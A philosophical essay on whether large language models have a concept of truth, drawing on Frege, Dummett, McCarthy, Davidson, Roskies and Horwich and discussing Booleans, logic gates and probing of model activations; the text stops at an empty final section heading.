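# Do language models have a concept of truth and falsity?

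## Truth, the word "true", and how language models work

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can tell many true statements from false ones. They use the words "true" and "false" much as people do, and researchers have found numerical patterns inside them that differ between true and false statements. No programmer wrote a notion of truth into them. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether these abilities and patterns amount to a concept of truth, meaning the ability to think of statements or beliefs as true or false. Some doubt that the question has a clear meaning.

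A room is at 10 degrees, but a broken thermometer on the wall shows 25. A program connected to the thermometer reads the number and records the room as warm. Somebody types "It is 25 degrees in this room" into a language model and mentions the frost on the inside of the window, and the model answers that the sentence is probably false. A person walks in, sees her breath and thinks that the thermometer must be wrong.

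The thermometer and the program are both wrong, and neither can register that it is wrong. The language model has at least produced the right word. The person has gone further by considering a claim about the room and rejecting it. Arguments about language models often confuse these three things.

One is being in a state that happens to be right. When the temperature is 10, a working thermometer shows 10, and it is right about the temperature without having anything to do with statements. Being right in this sense still requires a standard of correctness. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example of a frog whose brain state responds to flies and sometimes to bees. If the state is about whatever causes it, it is about flies-or-bees and can never be mistaken. To count the response to a bee as a mistake, we need to say what the state is for. This is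 usually settled by a history of selection, such as evolution or learning, or by a designer's intentions. A thermometer that shows 25 when the temperature is 10 is wrong because its makers built it to show the temperature.

Sorting statements, or responding one way to true ones and another way to false ones, is a different achievement. The philosopher Robert Brandom's *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism* gives reasons not to be too impressed by sorting in general. A parrot can learn to squawk "That's red" at red things, and even a lump of iron sorts its surroundings, since it rusts in some and not in others. On Brandom's account, the parrot has no grasp of what follows from what. It does not treat "That's red" as ruling out "That's green", or as following from "That's scarlet". A parrot that squawked at false sentences would lack this grasp too, however accurate it was.

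To have a concept of truth is to be able to think of a statement as true or false. For example, a person in a cold room who calls a thermometer's reading false will stop relying on it, drop whatever she had concluded from it, and perhaps wonder why the thermometer was wrong. Philosophers disagree about how much of this a concept of truth requires. Having the concept is separate from being right, since a person who is wrong about nearly everything can still understand what it is to be wrong, and an encyclopedia has no concepts even though it contains many true sentences.

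### Truth values, propositions and disquotation

The relevant sense of "true" contrasts with "false". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets aside phrases like "true friend", where "true" contrasts with "fake" or "insincere".

Logicians assign statements labels called truth values, usually "true" and "false". The logician Gottlob Frege gave truth values a central place in the study of meaning in the 1890s. He treated a phrase such as "is a city" as a function, a rule that takes in an object and gives back a value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth Values* (2010) gives the example that "is a city" returns "true" for Kyiv and "false" for Mount Everest. The word "not" is a function that takes in a truth value and gives back the opposite one. A truth value leaves out everything about a sentence except whether it is true, so "Kyiv is a city" and "5 is a prime number" have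 the same truth value. On Frege's view, the two sentences even name the same object, which he called the True. Logicians can work with these labels without settling what truth is, and ordinary software can process them too, using a Boolean data type whose only two values are named true and false.

A proposition is what a statement says. "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiß" are two sentences that express one proposition. The same words can also express different propositions, as in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions*. Smith looks out of a window in London and believes that it is raining. Ramirez wakes up in Madrid and, going by yesterday's forecast, believes that it is raining there. Both would put their belief in the same words, but Smith is right and Ramirez is wrong, so they cannot believe the same thing. Many philosophers therefore hold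 that truth and falsity belong primarily to propositions, and that sentences are true or false because of the propositions they express. Others doubt that propositions exist. Two red things are alike without both being related to some third thing, and perhaps the same goes for two sentences with the same meaning. Whichever side is right, the distinction between a sentence's wording and its meaning matters for language models, because a system that reacts to wording alone might accept the English sentence and reject the German one.

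The truth predicate is the phrase "is true", applied to a statement or a belief, as in "What Smith believes is true". Disquotation is the step from "'Snow is white' is true" to "Snow is white", and back. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997) quotes on the point, put it this way: "By calling the sentence true, we call snow white." The general pattern is

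⟨p⟩ is true if and only if p,

where any declarative sentence can take the place of p, and the brackets turn that sentence into a name for itself or for the proposition it expresses.

On the usual view, people need the truth predicate to generalize, even if it only adds words that disquotation can remove. Suppose Jones trusts Smith completely. Jones accepts that if Smith says that birds are dinosaurs, then birds are dinosaurs, and accepts the same for anything else Smith might say. To state this in general without the truth predicate, we would want something like "For all p, if Smith says that p, then p", but English has no pronoun that can stand in for a whole sentence in that last position. With the truth predicate, we can say "Everything Smith says is true." Removing "is true" from that sentence leaves "Everything Smith says", which is not a sentence.

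Deflationists hold that the notion of truth consists only of the pattern above and its usefulness for generalizing. Their opponents accept the pattern but think that something explains it, for example that true statements correspond to the facts. On either view, disquotation by itself is weak evidence of a concept of truth, because a few lines of code can delete a pair of quotation marks and the words "is true". Using the generalization also requires inference. Someone who believes that everything Smith says is true, and then hears Smith say that birds are dinosaurs, has to combine the two to conclude that birds are dinosaurs.

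### What a language model is

A language model is an artificial neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections that each have a numerical weight. An automatic procedure sets the weights. It runs the network on examples, measures its error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats these steps over an enormous number of examples.

For language models the task is text prediction. The model receives a stretch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes a probability for every token that might come next:

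P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁).

After "To be or not to", a language model might give the highest probability to "be". To write text, the system picks a likely token, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text.

The model turns each token into a list of numbers, and each layer revises these lists using the other tokens. For example, in Millière and Buckner's sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", the model has to connect "it" with "class" and not with "student". An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one piece of text. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as truth, from activations. A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about the property, but it takes further experiments to find out whether the model uses that information.

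Developers first train a language model to predict text, using trillions of words from websites, books and other sources. The resulting model can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions. To turn it into an assistant, developers then do post-training, in which they train the model on sample conversations and then on human rankings of its answers, which favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. Many recent models also learn to write out reasoning before they answer, often with rewards for correct answers.

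Truth plays no direct part in the text-prediction score. After "Members of the Flat Earth Society believe that the Earth is", the best prediction is "flat". Accuracy does affect the score in post-training, however. A model may also need to keep track of a good deal to predict text well, and only an examination of the trained model can show what it keeps track of. It therefore doesn't follow that a language model can have nothing to do with truth because all it does is predict words. Millière and Buckner call this kind of inference the redescription fallacy. It confuses the goal that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. Rejecting the inference still leaves open whether a model acquired some grasp of truth in training.

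### What "emergent" means

People who think language models have a concept of truth usually describe it as emergent, meaning that nobody designed it in and that it arises in a whole whose parts lack it. In a model, it would arise during training. "Emergent" has a modest sense and a much stronger one, and Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, separates them by what someone could deduce from the parts.

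In the modest sense, which Chalmers calls weak emergence, the behavior of the whole is surprising but still follows from the parts and the rules they follow. His example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules about their neighbors. In the best-known one, the Game of Life, small patterns called gliders move across the grid. Someone who had only read the rules would probably not expect gliders, but anyone can derive them by applying the rules step by step. Nobody could deduce a strongly emergent phenomenon, even in principle, however much they knew about the parts. Chalmers thinks there is exactly one clear case, conscious experience, and that it calls for new fundamental laws of nature. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, also recognizes two forms, a weak one that fits with the view that everything is physical and a strong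 one that does not.

Claims about language models normally use the modest sense of "emergent". The weights are stored and the activations are computed by arithmetic, so with enough time one could work out by hand why a model gave the word "false" the probability it did. In notes from 1990 that he attached to the later paper, Chalmers lists neural networks among the cases where the high-level behavior is deducible. He writes that networks nonetheless seem more emergent than ordinary programs because a program's complicated behavior comes from the complicated structure its programmers gave it, whereas a network combines simple units in simple ways, and "something stupid buys you something smart". But he also concludes that emergence is partly psychological, since it depends on what an observer finds interesting and hard to work out. If that is right, calling a model's handling of truth emergent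 describes where it came from and how surprising it is, but not whether it amounts to a concept.

Othello-GPT is a small, well-studied example of emergence in the modest sense. Researchers trained it only on transcripts of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. As Millière and Buckner recount, probes could then read the state of the board from the model's activations, although nobody had programmed a board into it. When researchers altered the activations to "flip" a square, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Later work, though, found what looks like a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules instead of one consistent procedure for tracking the board. Similarly, a model might use a patchwork of partial cues that looks like a single notion of truth on most of the statements people test.

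Some people also dispute whether such abilities should be called emergent, since researchers can often trace them to the training text. It is unsurprising that a model trained on thousands of chess games can produce plausible chess moves. Similarly, the training text contains many examples of people calling things true or false, correcting each other, and arguing about who was lying. This objection is stronger against people who treat the ability as a marvel than against the modest claim that nobody designed it in, which can be true even if the ability comes from the data. The objection raises the harder question of whether the model has learned the concept of truth from this text or only how people talk about truth.

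Miller (2017), in *Language and Ontological Emergence*, proposes that truth-evaluability, the property of being open to assessment as true or false, is strongly emergent in language. A sentence can have this property without being true. Miller counts "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" as truth-evaluable because it has the right grammatical form, even though it may have no truth value. The question "Who killed Bill?" is good English but is not truth-evaluable, and neither is the phrase "a table".

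Miller works within Noam Chomsky's theory of grammar and asks which of its components makes sentences capable of being true or false. Single words don't have this property. The operation that combines words can't be the source, since it also builds "Mary's smile", which is neither true nor false. The links between language and the rest of the mind can't be the source either, because the theory stipulates that they add no content. Miller also argues that the way a sentence's parts are arranged cannot be the whole explanation. The clause "Caesar destroyed Syracuse" can stand alone or occur within "Mary believed that Caesar destroyed Syracuse", but in the longer sentence it is not assessed as true or false, because what matters there is whether Mary believed it.

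The argument is ingenious, but it probably does not establish strong emergence. Whether a sentence stands alone as a main clause is itself a fact about structure, so a structural explanation of truth-evaluability can include it. And if propositions are what people believe, then what Mary believed is true or false in its own right, even inside the longer sentence. Miller himself says that he cannot rule out a structural explanation, and claims only that emergence is at least as plausible. He also limits the proposal to sentences that the human language faculty produces, and allows that other systems might produce truth-evaluable sentences in another way.

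## Why a Boolean value in a program is not a concept of truth

Computers had values named "true" and "false" decades before anyone built a large language model, but such a value is not a concept of truth. If it were, the software in a washing machine would have the concept, and the question about language models would be trivial. The fact that a computer holds only ones and zeros also does not show that a language model running on it cannot have a concept of truth, though some people argue that it does.

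### What programs do with "true" and "false"

Booleans, the true-or-false values of ordinary software, take their name from the nineteenth-century logician George Boole. Programs usually obtain one by comparing things. If a heating program has stored the number 15 as the temperature, the comparison "temperature < 18" produces true. Programs can then combine Booleans. "Not" turns each value into the other, "and" gives true only when both of its inputs are true, and "or" gives true when at least one of them is. Finally, a program can branch, which means that it does one thing when a value is true and another when it is false:

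if temperature < 18 and not window_open, then turn on the heating.

The names "true" and "false" help the programmer, but they don't affect the heating. If the programming language used "blue" and "green" instead, the heating would come on at the same times.

Languages also differ over which values count as true. Rosetta Code's *Boolean values* page, where programmers show how different languages handle the same task, lists dozens of conventions. In C, zero is false and every other number is true. BBC BASIC stores true as −1. In AWK, a language for processing text, any non-empty text counts as true, including the text "false", whereas FreeBASIC can convert that same text to the Boolean value false. The standard version of the calculator language bc lets the programmer decide which values represent true and false, and C# offers a variant with a third value for missing answers. In the lambda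 calculus, a minimal language in which everything is a function, true is the function that takes two alternatives and returns the first, and false returns the second.

Much of this is arguably just notation, like the difference between "true" and the German "wahr". All these versions of true and false behave the same way in branches and under "and", "or" and "not". If a Boolean has anything to do with truth, it must be because of this behavior. But the behavior doesn't even determine which of the two values is the true one.

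### One circuit, two readings

Small circuits called logic gates carry out these operations on voltages. *The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) describes a gate with two inputs and one output. Each input and output carries either a low voltage (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or a high one (1.0 to 1.5 volts). The output is high only when both inputs are high. The engineer Ralph Slutz gave much the same example around 1950.

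| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high is true | If high is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| low | high | low | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| high | low | low | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| high | high | high | true, true → true | false, false → false |

Anyone with a voltmeter can check the first three columns. The last two depend on which voltage we label true. If high is true, the circuit computes "and", because the output is true only when both inputs are true. If high is false, the same circuit computes "or", because the output is true whenever at least one input is true.

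Fresco and colleagues conclude that there is no fact about which of the two functions the gate, taken by itself, computes. They call this the indeterminacy of computation. The voltages still limit which functions the gate can be said to compute. As long as we label inputs and outputs in the same way, no labeling makes this gate compute "exclusive or", which gives true when exactly one input is true.

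Some gates compute the same function whichever voltage we read as true. A "not" gate, for example, turns high into low and low into high, so it computes "not" on either reading. Fresco and colleagues point out that the same holds for any circuit built only from gates with this symmetry. But because of the symmetry, knowing that a gate computes "not" gives us no reason to call one voltage true rather than the other.

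In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir traces a second source of indeterminacy to the way people group physical states before labeling them. Imagine a circuit with three voltage levels, whose output is low when both inputs are low, high when both are high, and medium in every other case. Even if everyone agrees that high is true and low is false, the circuit computes "or" if we count medium as high and "and" if we count it as low.

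Philosophers have tried to avoid this result. Joe Dewhurst proposes to identify a computation by the circuit's physical properties, such as its voltages, without using labels. Fresco and colleagues object that an "and" gate running between 0 and 10 volts would then compute a different function from one running between 50 and 100. Curtis-Trudel accepts that one system can carry out several computations under different labeling schemes, but argues that it has a unique computational identity once we fix the scheme. That is probably enough for an engineer. But neither account helps anyone who hopes to find truth in the circuit, because Dewhurst's does without the labels and Curtis-Trudel's takes them as given.

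### Dummett on winning and truth

The philosopher Michael Dummett raised a similar difficulty about logic in his essay *Truth* (1959), criticizing Frege's view that sentences stand for one of two objects, the True and the False. Dummett compares truth with winning a board game. Suppose we describe a game by giving the opening position and the permitted moves, and then sort the final positions into two classes called "win" and "lose". Unless our listener already knows what winning is, we have not told her that the players are trying to win. Dummett imagines a variant of chess in which each player tries to get checkmated. It would be a different game, in which a good move in ordinary chess would often be terrible, but the two games would have the same formal description.

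A table of truth values has the same gap. It sorts combinations of inputs into two classes but leaves out the fact that people who make statements aim to make true ones, and Dummett holds that this aim is part of the concept of truth. Frege did add an account of assertion, the act of saying something as true and taking responsibility for it, but Dummett thinks he added it too late. If sentences had their meanings before anyone asserted anything, there could be people who expressed the same thoughts as we do but whose practice was to deny them rather than assert them. The gate is a small example of this problem, since its voltages are equally compatible with both readings, just as the rules are equally compatible with chess and its opposite.

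Disquotation separates true sentences from false ones only for someone who already understands them. "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, so someone who understands the sentence can check it by looking at snow. But if we then explain understanding the sentence as knowing when it is true, as Frege's approach does, we are explaining truth and understanding in terms of each other. Disquotation helps even less with the gate, because the gate's voltages have no meaning to start from.

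One could also doubt that aiming at truth is part of the concept of truth, since liars understand truth perfectly well. A strict deflationist would say that Dummett describes conversation correctly but mistakes the aim of assertion for part of the concept of truth. The case against Booleans does not depend on settling this dispute, because it needs only the weaker claim that sorting things into two classes does not make either of them the class of truths.

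### Can the surrounding machine fix the labels?

Gates are usually parts of machines, and the machine can give us a reason to prefer one reading. Shagrir's example is a gate whose output is high when at least one input is high, the mirror image of the gate in the table. He connects it to a robotic arm that has a pressure sensor on each side of its gripping surface. In one arrangement, high voltage represents pressure, and the arm moves when there is pressure on at least one side. We would explain this movement by saying that the gate computes "or". In another arrangement, low voltage represents pressure, and the arm moves only when there is pressure on both sides. We would explain this movement by saying that the same gate computes "and".

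Shagrir concludes that what the voltages represent determines which function the gate computes. Other philosophers, including Mark Sprevak, also appeal to meaning in this way. Frances Egan, whose book Shagrir was discussing, disagrees. In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, she argues that the relevant facts are ordinary causal ones about how differences in voltage affect the arm. Once we have described those facts, she thinks, meaning determines nothing further, and talk of what the voltages represent is only a gloss.

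Either way, the relabeling argument shows only that a gate on its own does not determine which state is truth. Facts about the surrounding machine may do so. Fresco and colleagues accept the indeterminacy but allow that neighboring structures can rule out one of the readings. The machine may even supply a rough substitute for Dummett's missing aim, since the arm's makers built it to respond to pressure.

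The wiring does, however, link one voltage to pressure on the left side of the arm. We can call that voltage "true", but "pressure" would be just as good a name. If a sensor jams and the voltage indicates pressure when nothing is touching the arm, the arm can't treat its own state as wrong, just as the broken thermometer can't. To do that, it would need to distinguish what the sensor indicates from what is actually touching the arm, and have some way for the two to disagree.

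### Databases, proof checkers and a thermostat with beliefs

A Boolean in more elaborate software is a better candidate for a concept of truth. A library's database might answer the query "Is there a copy of *Middlemarch* on the shelf?" with true or false. This value corresponds to a statement and changes when the records change. The labels also have a settled meaning, because librarians act on them. But if somebody steals the book, the query will keep returning true until a librarian corrects the record. The value depends on the records, and it is about the shelf only to the extent that people keep the records accurate.

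A programmer could add a column called "record is accurate" and make every query skip the records where that column holds false. This Boolean is about a record, and it does a little of what the word "false" does for a person, since the rest of the program stops using the record. Truth maintenance systems, which AI researchers have built since the 1970s, go further. They store the reasons for each conclusion and withdraw the conclusion when its reasons no longer hold. Such a program behaves partly as we would expect of someone who grasps that a statement is false. The difference comes from how the program organizes records, reasons and withdrawals, because the Boolean is the same as the one in the washing machine.

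A proof checker is a program that takes a proposed proof and tests each step against a list of rules. Its results depend on what follows from what, which Brandom's parrot had no grasp of. But accepting a proof establishes only that the conclusion follows from the axioms. Given the axioms "All birds can fly" and "Penguins are birds", the checker will accept a proof of "Penguins can fly". Even true axioms would not make "accepted" mean "true". Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if a set of axioms is consistent, covers basic arithmetic, and can be listed by a program, then some true statements about numbers cannot be proved from it.

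The computer scientist John McCarthy argues in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that even a thermostat can have beliefs. On his account, it can believe that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, or that it is OK, and its goal is for the room to be OK. McCarthy admits that we can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it, and that he makes the claim partly to provoke. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), the philosopher John Searle calls McCarthy's claim his favorite of the exaggerated claims people have made for computers.

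McCarthy's standards for attributing beliefs to a machine are stricter than the mockery suggests. The beliefs should be fairly consistent, change sensibly as information comes in, and explain what the machine does given its goals. We should also attribute as few beliefs as possible, so we shouldn't attribute any to a stone. McCarthy compares the task to solving a cryptogram. People don't prove that a solution is unique, but they almost never find a second one unless the message is very short.

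This comparison suggests an answer to the relabeling problem: a single gate, like a very short cryptogram, has too little structure to rule out rival readings. I think this answer is good but incomplete. A circuit's size can't settle which reading is right, because swapping true and false throughout gives a second consistent reading of any circuit, however large. We reject most rival solutions to a cryptogram because they turn the message into nonsense. To reject a reading of a machine on similar grounds, we would have to find that it made nonsense of how the machine's states fit its surroundings and goals.

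McCarthy credits the thermostat with beliefs but not with concepts. On his account, it believes that the room is too cold, but "there is no need to say that it understands the concept" of being too cold. It also has no beliefs about its own beliefs. McCarthy describes a time when his house was too hot upstairs, though neither thermostat had a mistaken belief. The controller had tried to turn off the hot water, but a valve was stuck, and the system could not detect that the attempt had failed. He imagines a better system that would check whether its actions had worked and report when they had not.

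Thinking that a belief is false requires a thought about that belief, and McCarthy's thermostat has no such thoughts. McCarthy holds that the machines of his time rarely had beliefs about beliefs, but he sees no barrier in principle, and he thinks programs that reason about what they don't know would need them. He also describes a program that would store sentences about the world, infer new ones, and act on its conclusions. Such a program could treat a sentence as true by storing and using it, with no Boolean attached, so a system doesn't need a Boolean to take things to be true.

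### From bits to language models

A language model is also software, and the computer stores its numbers as patterns of bits. No bit has a concept of truth, but it does not follow from this alone that the model lacks one. That inference commits the fallacy of composition, which is the assumption that a whole must be like its parts.

A whole can have a property that none of its parts has if the property depends on how the parts are arranged. Containing gold doesn't depend on arrangement, so a statue contains no gold if none of its parts does. But the sentence "Snow is white" is true, although none of its words is true or false by itself. Similarly, in the Game of Life, each cell turns on, stays on or turns off depending only on how many of its eight neighbors are on. No single cell can add two and two, but McCarthy recounts that John Conway and Bill Gosper showed that patterns of cells can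 form self-copying universal computers, which can carry out any computation a computer can, given enough room and time.

Anyone who argues from the bits therefore needs a reason to think that a concept is more like gold than like computation. Somebody might hold that concepts require consciousness and that no arrangement of bits is conscious, but both claims would need their own defense. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, discusses the related complaint that language models "at bottom" only stitch words together by probability. He replies that what humans do at bottom is fire neurons, and almost everyone agrees that this yields meaning. Rapaport himself finds it unclear whether language models understand language at all, and his comparison shows only that the low-level description leaves the question open. It doesn't show that language models have concepts, because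 an arrangement of parts can also fail to produce the property, just as most patterns in the Game of Life are not computers.

The bits in a language model encode weights and activations. A 1 among them is a digit in some number and does not mark any statement as true. Engineers could run the same model on hardware in which low voltage stood for 1, and its answers would be the same. A model can reply "false" to "Snow is black" without any Boolean in the machine standing for the falsity of that sentence.

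If a model has a concept of truth, it must appear at a higher level, in how the model handles statements and perhaps in the signals that researchers have found in activations. The relabeling argument is harder to make at that level. Suppose we swapped "true" and "false" in everything a model wrote. It would call "Snow is white" false while still describing snow as white, and the mismatch would reveal the swap. That does not show that the model has the concept, but the model's writing gives us more evidence than the gate's four rows of voltages.

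A better argument that language models have no concept of truth is about what they learn rather than what they are made of. Van Roy (2023) wrote in *ChatGPT and the concept of 'truth'* that the technology behind ChatGPT "contains no notion of truth" and that training does not produce one. In his view, a person who wonders whether a statement is true imagines a model of reality and checks whether the statement holds in it, but language models cannot do this because they only combine pieces of text by similarities of form. Van Roy does not commit the fallacy of composition, because his claim is about what training produces, and evidence can count for or against it.

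Van Roy stressed that nobody could assume ChatGPT's proofs and programs were correct, but models have become far more reliable at both since 2023. Unreliability was also weak evidence that they lacked a concept of truth, since a system can have the concept and still make mistakes. His claim that language models have no model of the world is a more serious objection. Othello-GPT is some evidence against it, though an Othello board is much simpler than the world. Van Roy may still be right that a concept of truth requires some way of comparing a statement with how things are. The fact that a language model runs on bits doesn't settle whether it can make that comparison, which depends on what it has learned.

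## What having a concept of truth requires

Van Roy thinks that a concept of truth involves comparing statements with a picture of how things are. Other philosophers require much more or much less. Donald Davidson held that nobody can have even a simple belief without a concept of truth, or a concept of truth without a language. Paul Horwich holds that grasping the word "true" takes little more than accepting disquotation. Philosophers who study how language models work internally look for a state that functions as a concept of truth. A language model could meet one of these standards and fail another.

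### Davidson's argument from surprise

Davidson, in *Rational Animals* (1982), asks whether creatures without language can think. The philosopher Norman Malcolm had claimed that a dog chasing a cat can believe that the cat went up an oak tree. Davidson doubts this. He argues that to have a belief about an oak tree, the dog would need many other beliefs about trees, for example that they burn, and many of these would have to be true. Otherwise, we would have no reason to say its belief was about a tree.

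People often explain what dogs do by attributing beliefs to them, and usually have no better explanation. Davidson replies that a useful explanation can still be wrong. Someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might explain a missile's path by supposing that it wanted to destroy an airplane. The guess would be reasonable, but only the missile's builders had that desire.

Davidson's argument that thought requires language has four premises:

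1. Anyone who wants, hopes or fears something also has beliefs.
2. Anyone who has beliefs has the concept of a belief.
3. Anyone who has the concept of a belief has the concept of objective truth, which is the idea that things are a certain way whatever anyone believes.
4. Anyone who has the concept of objective truth has a language.

The first premise depends on the point about oak trees. A dog that hopes the cat is up the oak needs the same background beliefs as a dog that believes it is.

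To support the second premise, Davidson imagines that he believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket, and is surprised to find no coin. To be surprised, he must not only stop believing in the coin but also notice a contrast between his earlier and present beliefs. He thus comes to believe that his earlier belief was false, which is a belief about a belief. Davidson says a creature with no beliefs could be startled but not surprised. He claims that anyone with a general stock of beliefs must be open to surprises of this kind, though he does not claim that people constantly think about their own beliefs.

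The third premise is the hardest to dispute. A belief can be true or false, so anyone who thinks of something as a belief thinks of it as something that could be false. Davidson's belief, for example, was true only if there was a coin in his pocket, however sure he felt.

The fourth premise is that a concept of truth requires language. A creature can tell colors apart, learn from experience, and respond to new things as it did to similar old ones without distinguishing what it believes from what is the case. People who talk to each other do make this distinction, because two people who disagree must have the same proposition in mind and take it to be about a world they share. This supports the claim that language is enough for a concept of truth, but the argument needs language to be necessary, which Davidson admits he does not know how to prove.

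Davidson offers an analogy instead. A person bolted to the ground could see an object's direction but could not work out its distance. Someone who can move can look at the object from two places and calculate the distance. Davidson suggests that one creature alone is like the person who can't move. It needs another creature's point of view on the same object before it can think of the object as being a certain way regardless of how it seems, and language connects the two points of view.

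Ludwig's *Triangulation Triangulated* (2011) explains why Davidson thought conversation was important. To understand a speaker, we assume that she is mostly right about her surroundings and mostly rational. These assumptions sometimes conflict, and then we can often make better sense of her by supposing she is mistaken. Anyone who interprets other people therefore has regular use for the idea of a false belief. Davidson thought a creature with no use for the idea could not have it.

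But Ludwig argues that one person can provide both points of view. Suppose I think I see a man on a hillside. Two minutes later, from closer up, I see only a tree in the same place. Men do not turn into trees, so I have to give up one of my beliefs, and the obvious explanation is that my first belief was false. So I have a use for the idea of error without having talked to anyone. Ludwig adds that even if a second thinker were necessary, the two might not need a shared language. We attribute a mistake to a dog that barks up the wrong tree, and Davidson can't rule out such cases by assuming that thinkers must have language, since that is what he set out to prove.

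### Roskies's objections

In *Davidson on Believers* (2015), Roskies accepts the first premise of Davidson's argument but argues that the rest relies on an ambiguity. "The concept of a belief" can refer to a demanding ability, a very modest one, or something in between, and she argues that Davidson's conclusion does not follow on any of these readings.

On the demanding reading, someone with the concept of belief understands that another person can be mistaken about the world, and can tell when this is likely. Psychologists test for this by asking children what a character with a false belief will do. If children first pass at around four, as many psychologists think, then the second premise is false, because two-year-olds already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed" and plainly have beliefs. Some psychologists think that infants pass versions of the test that don't involve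 speech. If they are right, a creature can have the concept of belief without a language, and Davidson's argument from belief to language fails at a later step.

On the modest reading, having the concept only means grasping that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. Roskies thinks this reading best fits Davidson's remarks about surprise. She argues that the fourth premise fails on this reading, because infants and monkeys look longer at events that violate their expectations, such as when a screen drops to reveal one toy where there should be two.

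The intermediate reading requires being able to attribute mental states to others. Some low-ranking primates will approach food only when a dominant male can't see it, which suggests that they keep track of what he sees. Roskies concedes that there is no compelling evidence that animals attribute beliefs, as opposed to simpler states like seeing. But she finds no argument in Davidson that a creature must be able to do this to have beliefs itself. In her view, Davidson's argument sounds convincing because readers take "the concept of a belief" in the modest sense when they accept that having beliefs requires the concept, and in the demanding sense when they accept that the concept requires language.

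Roskies is probably right about the ambiguity, but the evidence from looking times is weaker than she suggests. A longer look could mean the infant is startled in Davidson's sense. Roskies says it may be enough for a child to compare an image of what she expected with what she sees, and to trust her eyes over the image. However, a heating controller could predict the temperature a minute ahead and replace its prediction whenever the sensor reading differed. The controller would end up with a more accurate number without ever treating the old one as false, just as the person in the coin example stops believing in the coin without being surprised.

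The second premise is the weakest part of Davidson's argument. A dog can probably expect its dinner without thinking about expectations. But the third premise does not depend on the second, and it gives us a test for a concept of truth, which is whether someone can treat a belief, including her own, as possibly false. The dispute over the fourth premise matters less for language models, which produce language whether or not thought requires it. Davidson thought language was enough because speakers share a world and know that they do, so he would not have accepted fluent sentences alone as sufficient.

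### What deflationists require

In *Truth*, Horwich (1998) defends a deflationary view that he calls minimalism. On this view, we have the word "true" so that we can generalize, as in "Everything Smith says is true", and accept a single claim without knowing exactly what it is. For example, a woman who trusts Oscar's judgment about food but doesn't catch his remark at dinner can still believe that what he said is true. If she then learns that he said eels are good, she can conclude that eels are good.

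On Horwich's account, a person understands "true" when she is inclined to accept instances of the disquotation pattern, such as the one about snow, and this inclination explains the rest of what she does with the word, including how she reasons about Oscar. The second condition makes the account more demanding. We could train a parrot, or write a short program, to say "yes" to every sentence of the right form, but this habit would not lead either of them to any conclusion about eels.

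The account also assumes that the person understands the sentence about snow. Dummett objected to explaining truth and understanding in terms of each other, and Horwich avoids this by explaining understanding in terms of use. Someone understands "Tachyons can travel back in time" if she grasps its grammar and knows how people use its words. If she also has the concept of truth, she can work out that the sentence is true if and only if tachyons can travel back in time, but she doesn't need to know this to understand the sentence.

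Falsity then takes only one more step:

⟨p⟩ is false if and only if not p.

Logic textbooks often define "not" with a table of truth values, but for Horwich this would be circular, because he has just used "not" to define falsity. He suggests that the meaning of "not" comes from how people use it. They accept certain laws of logic, such as "p or not p", and they find "not p" acceptable to the degree that they find "p" unacceptable. On a scale from 0 to 1, a person's confidence in a statement and in its denial should then add up to about 1.

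Even someone with a perfect grasp of "true" should not accept every instance of the pattern. Consider a version of the liar paradox:

THE PROPOSITION FORMULATED IN CAPITAL LETTERS IS NOT TRUE.

Suppose a proposition says of itself that it is not true. If it is true, then what it says holds, so it is not true. If it is not true, then that is just what it says, so it is true. Horwich's solution is to leave out of his theory the instances of "the proposition that p is true if and only if p" that lead to contradictions, and as few others as possible. He does not try to work out exactly which instances to leave out.

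A further difficulty is that someone might accept that "If snow is white, then snow is white" is true, and accept the same about grass and eels, without concluding that every proposition of the form "If p, then p" is true. Accepting many instances doesn't rule out exceptions. *A Deductive Solution to the Generalisation Problem for Horwich's Minimalism about Truth* (2023) proposes that a person can deduce the general claim from a single instance by treating it as arbitrary. Students of geometry do something similar when they prove a result about one triangle, using nothing special about it, and conclude that the result holds for all triangles. If this works, grasping the general claim takes some skill in logic but no richer concept of truth.

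Other philosophers who reject grand theories of truth disagree about what the word does in conversation. Lightbody's *Letting the Truth Out* contrasts Richard Rorty with Huw Price. For Rorty, speakers need only be sincere and give good reasons, and calling a claim true mostly means that it is very well justified. Price thinks this leaves something out, and he imagines a community whose members criticize each other for being insincere or incoherent but never for being wrong. When they agree, they mean something like "Ditto", as two diners might about a dish they both enjoy. Price claims that these people would have no reason to argue, since a disagreement would not show that anyone had made a mistake. Lightbody thinks Price confuses truth, the goal of inquiry, with truthfulness, which speakers owe each other. An honest witness who misremembers a face is still truthful, even though her testimony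 is false.

A deflationist could reply that Price's missing rule does not need the word "true". The rule is to say that eels are good only if eels are good, to say that snow is white only if snow is white, and so on. "Say only what is true" is a summary of these instructions. This is a good reply about the word, but Price's imaginary speakers could accept disquotation too, by calling a claim true whenever they were willing to make it. They would still see nothing wrong with two people making contradictory claims. Accepting disquotation therefore does not guarantee that someone treats a false claim as a mistake, so we have to test for that separately.

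### Internal states that work like concepts

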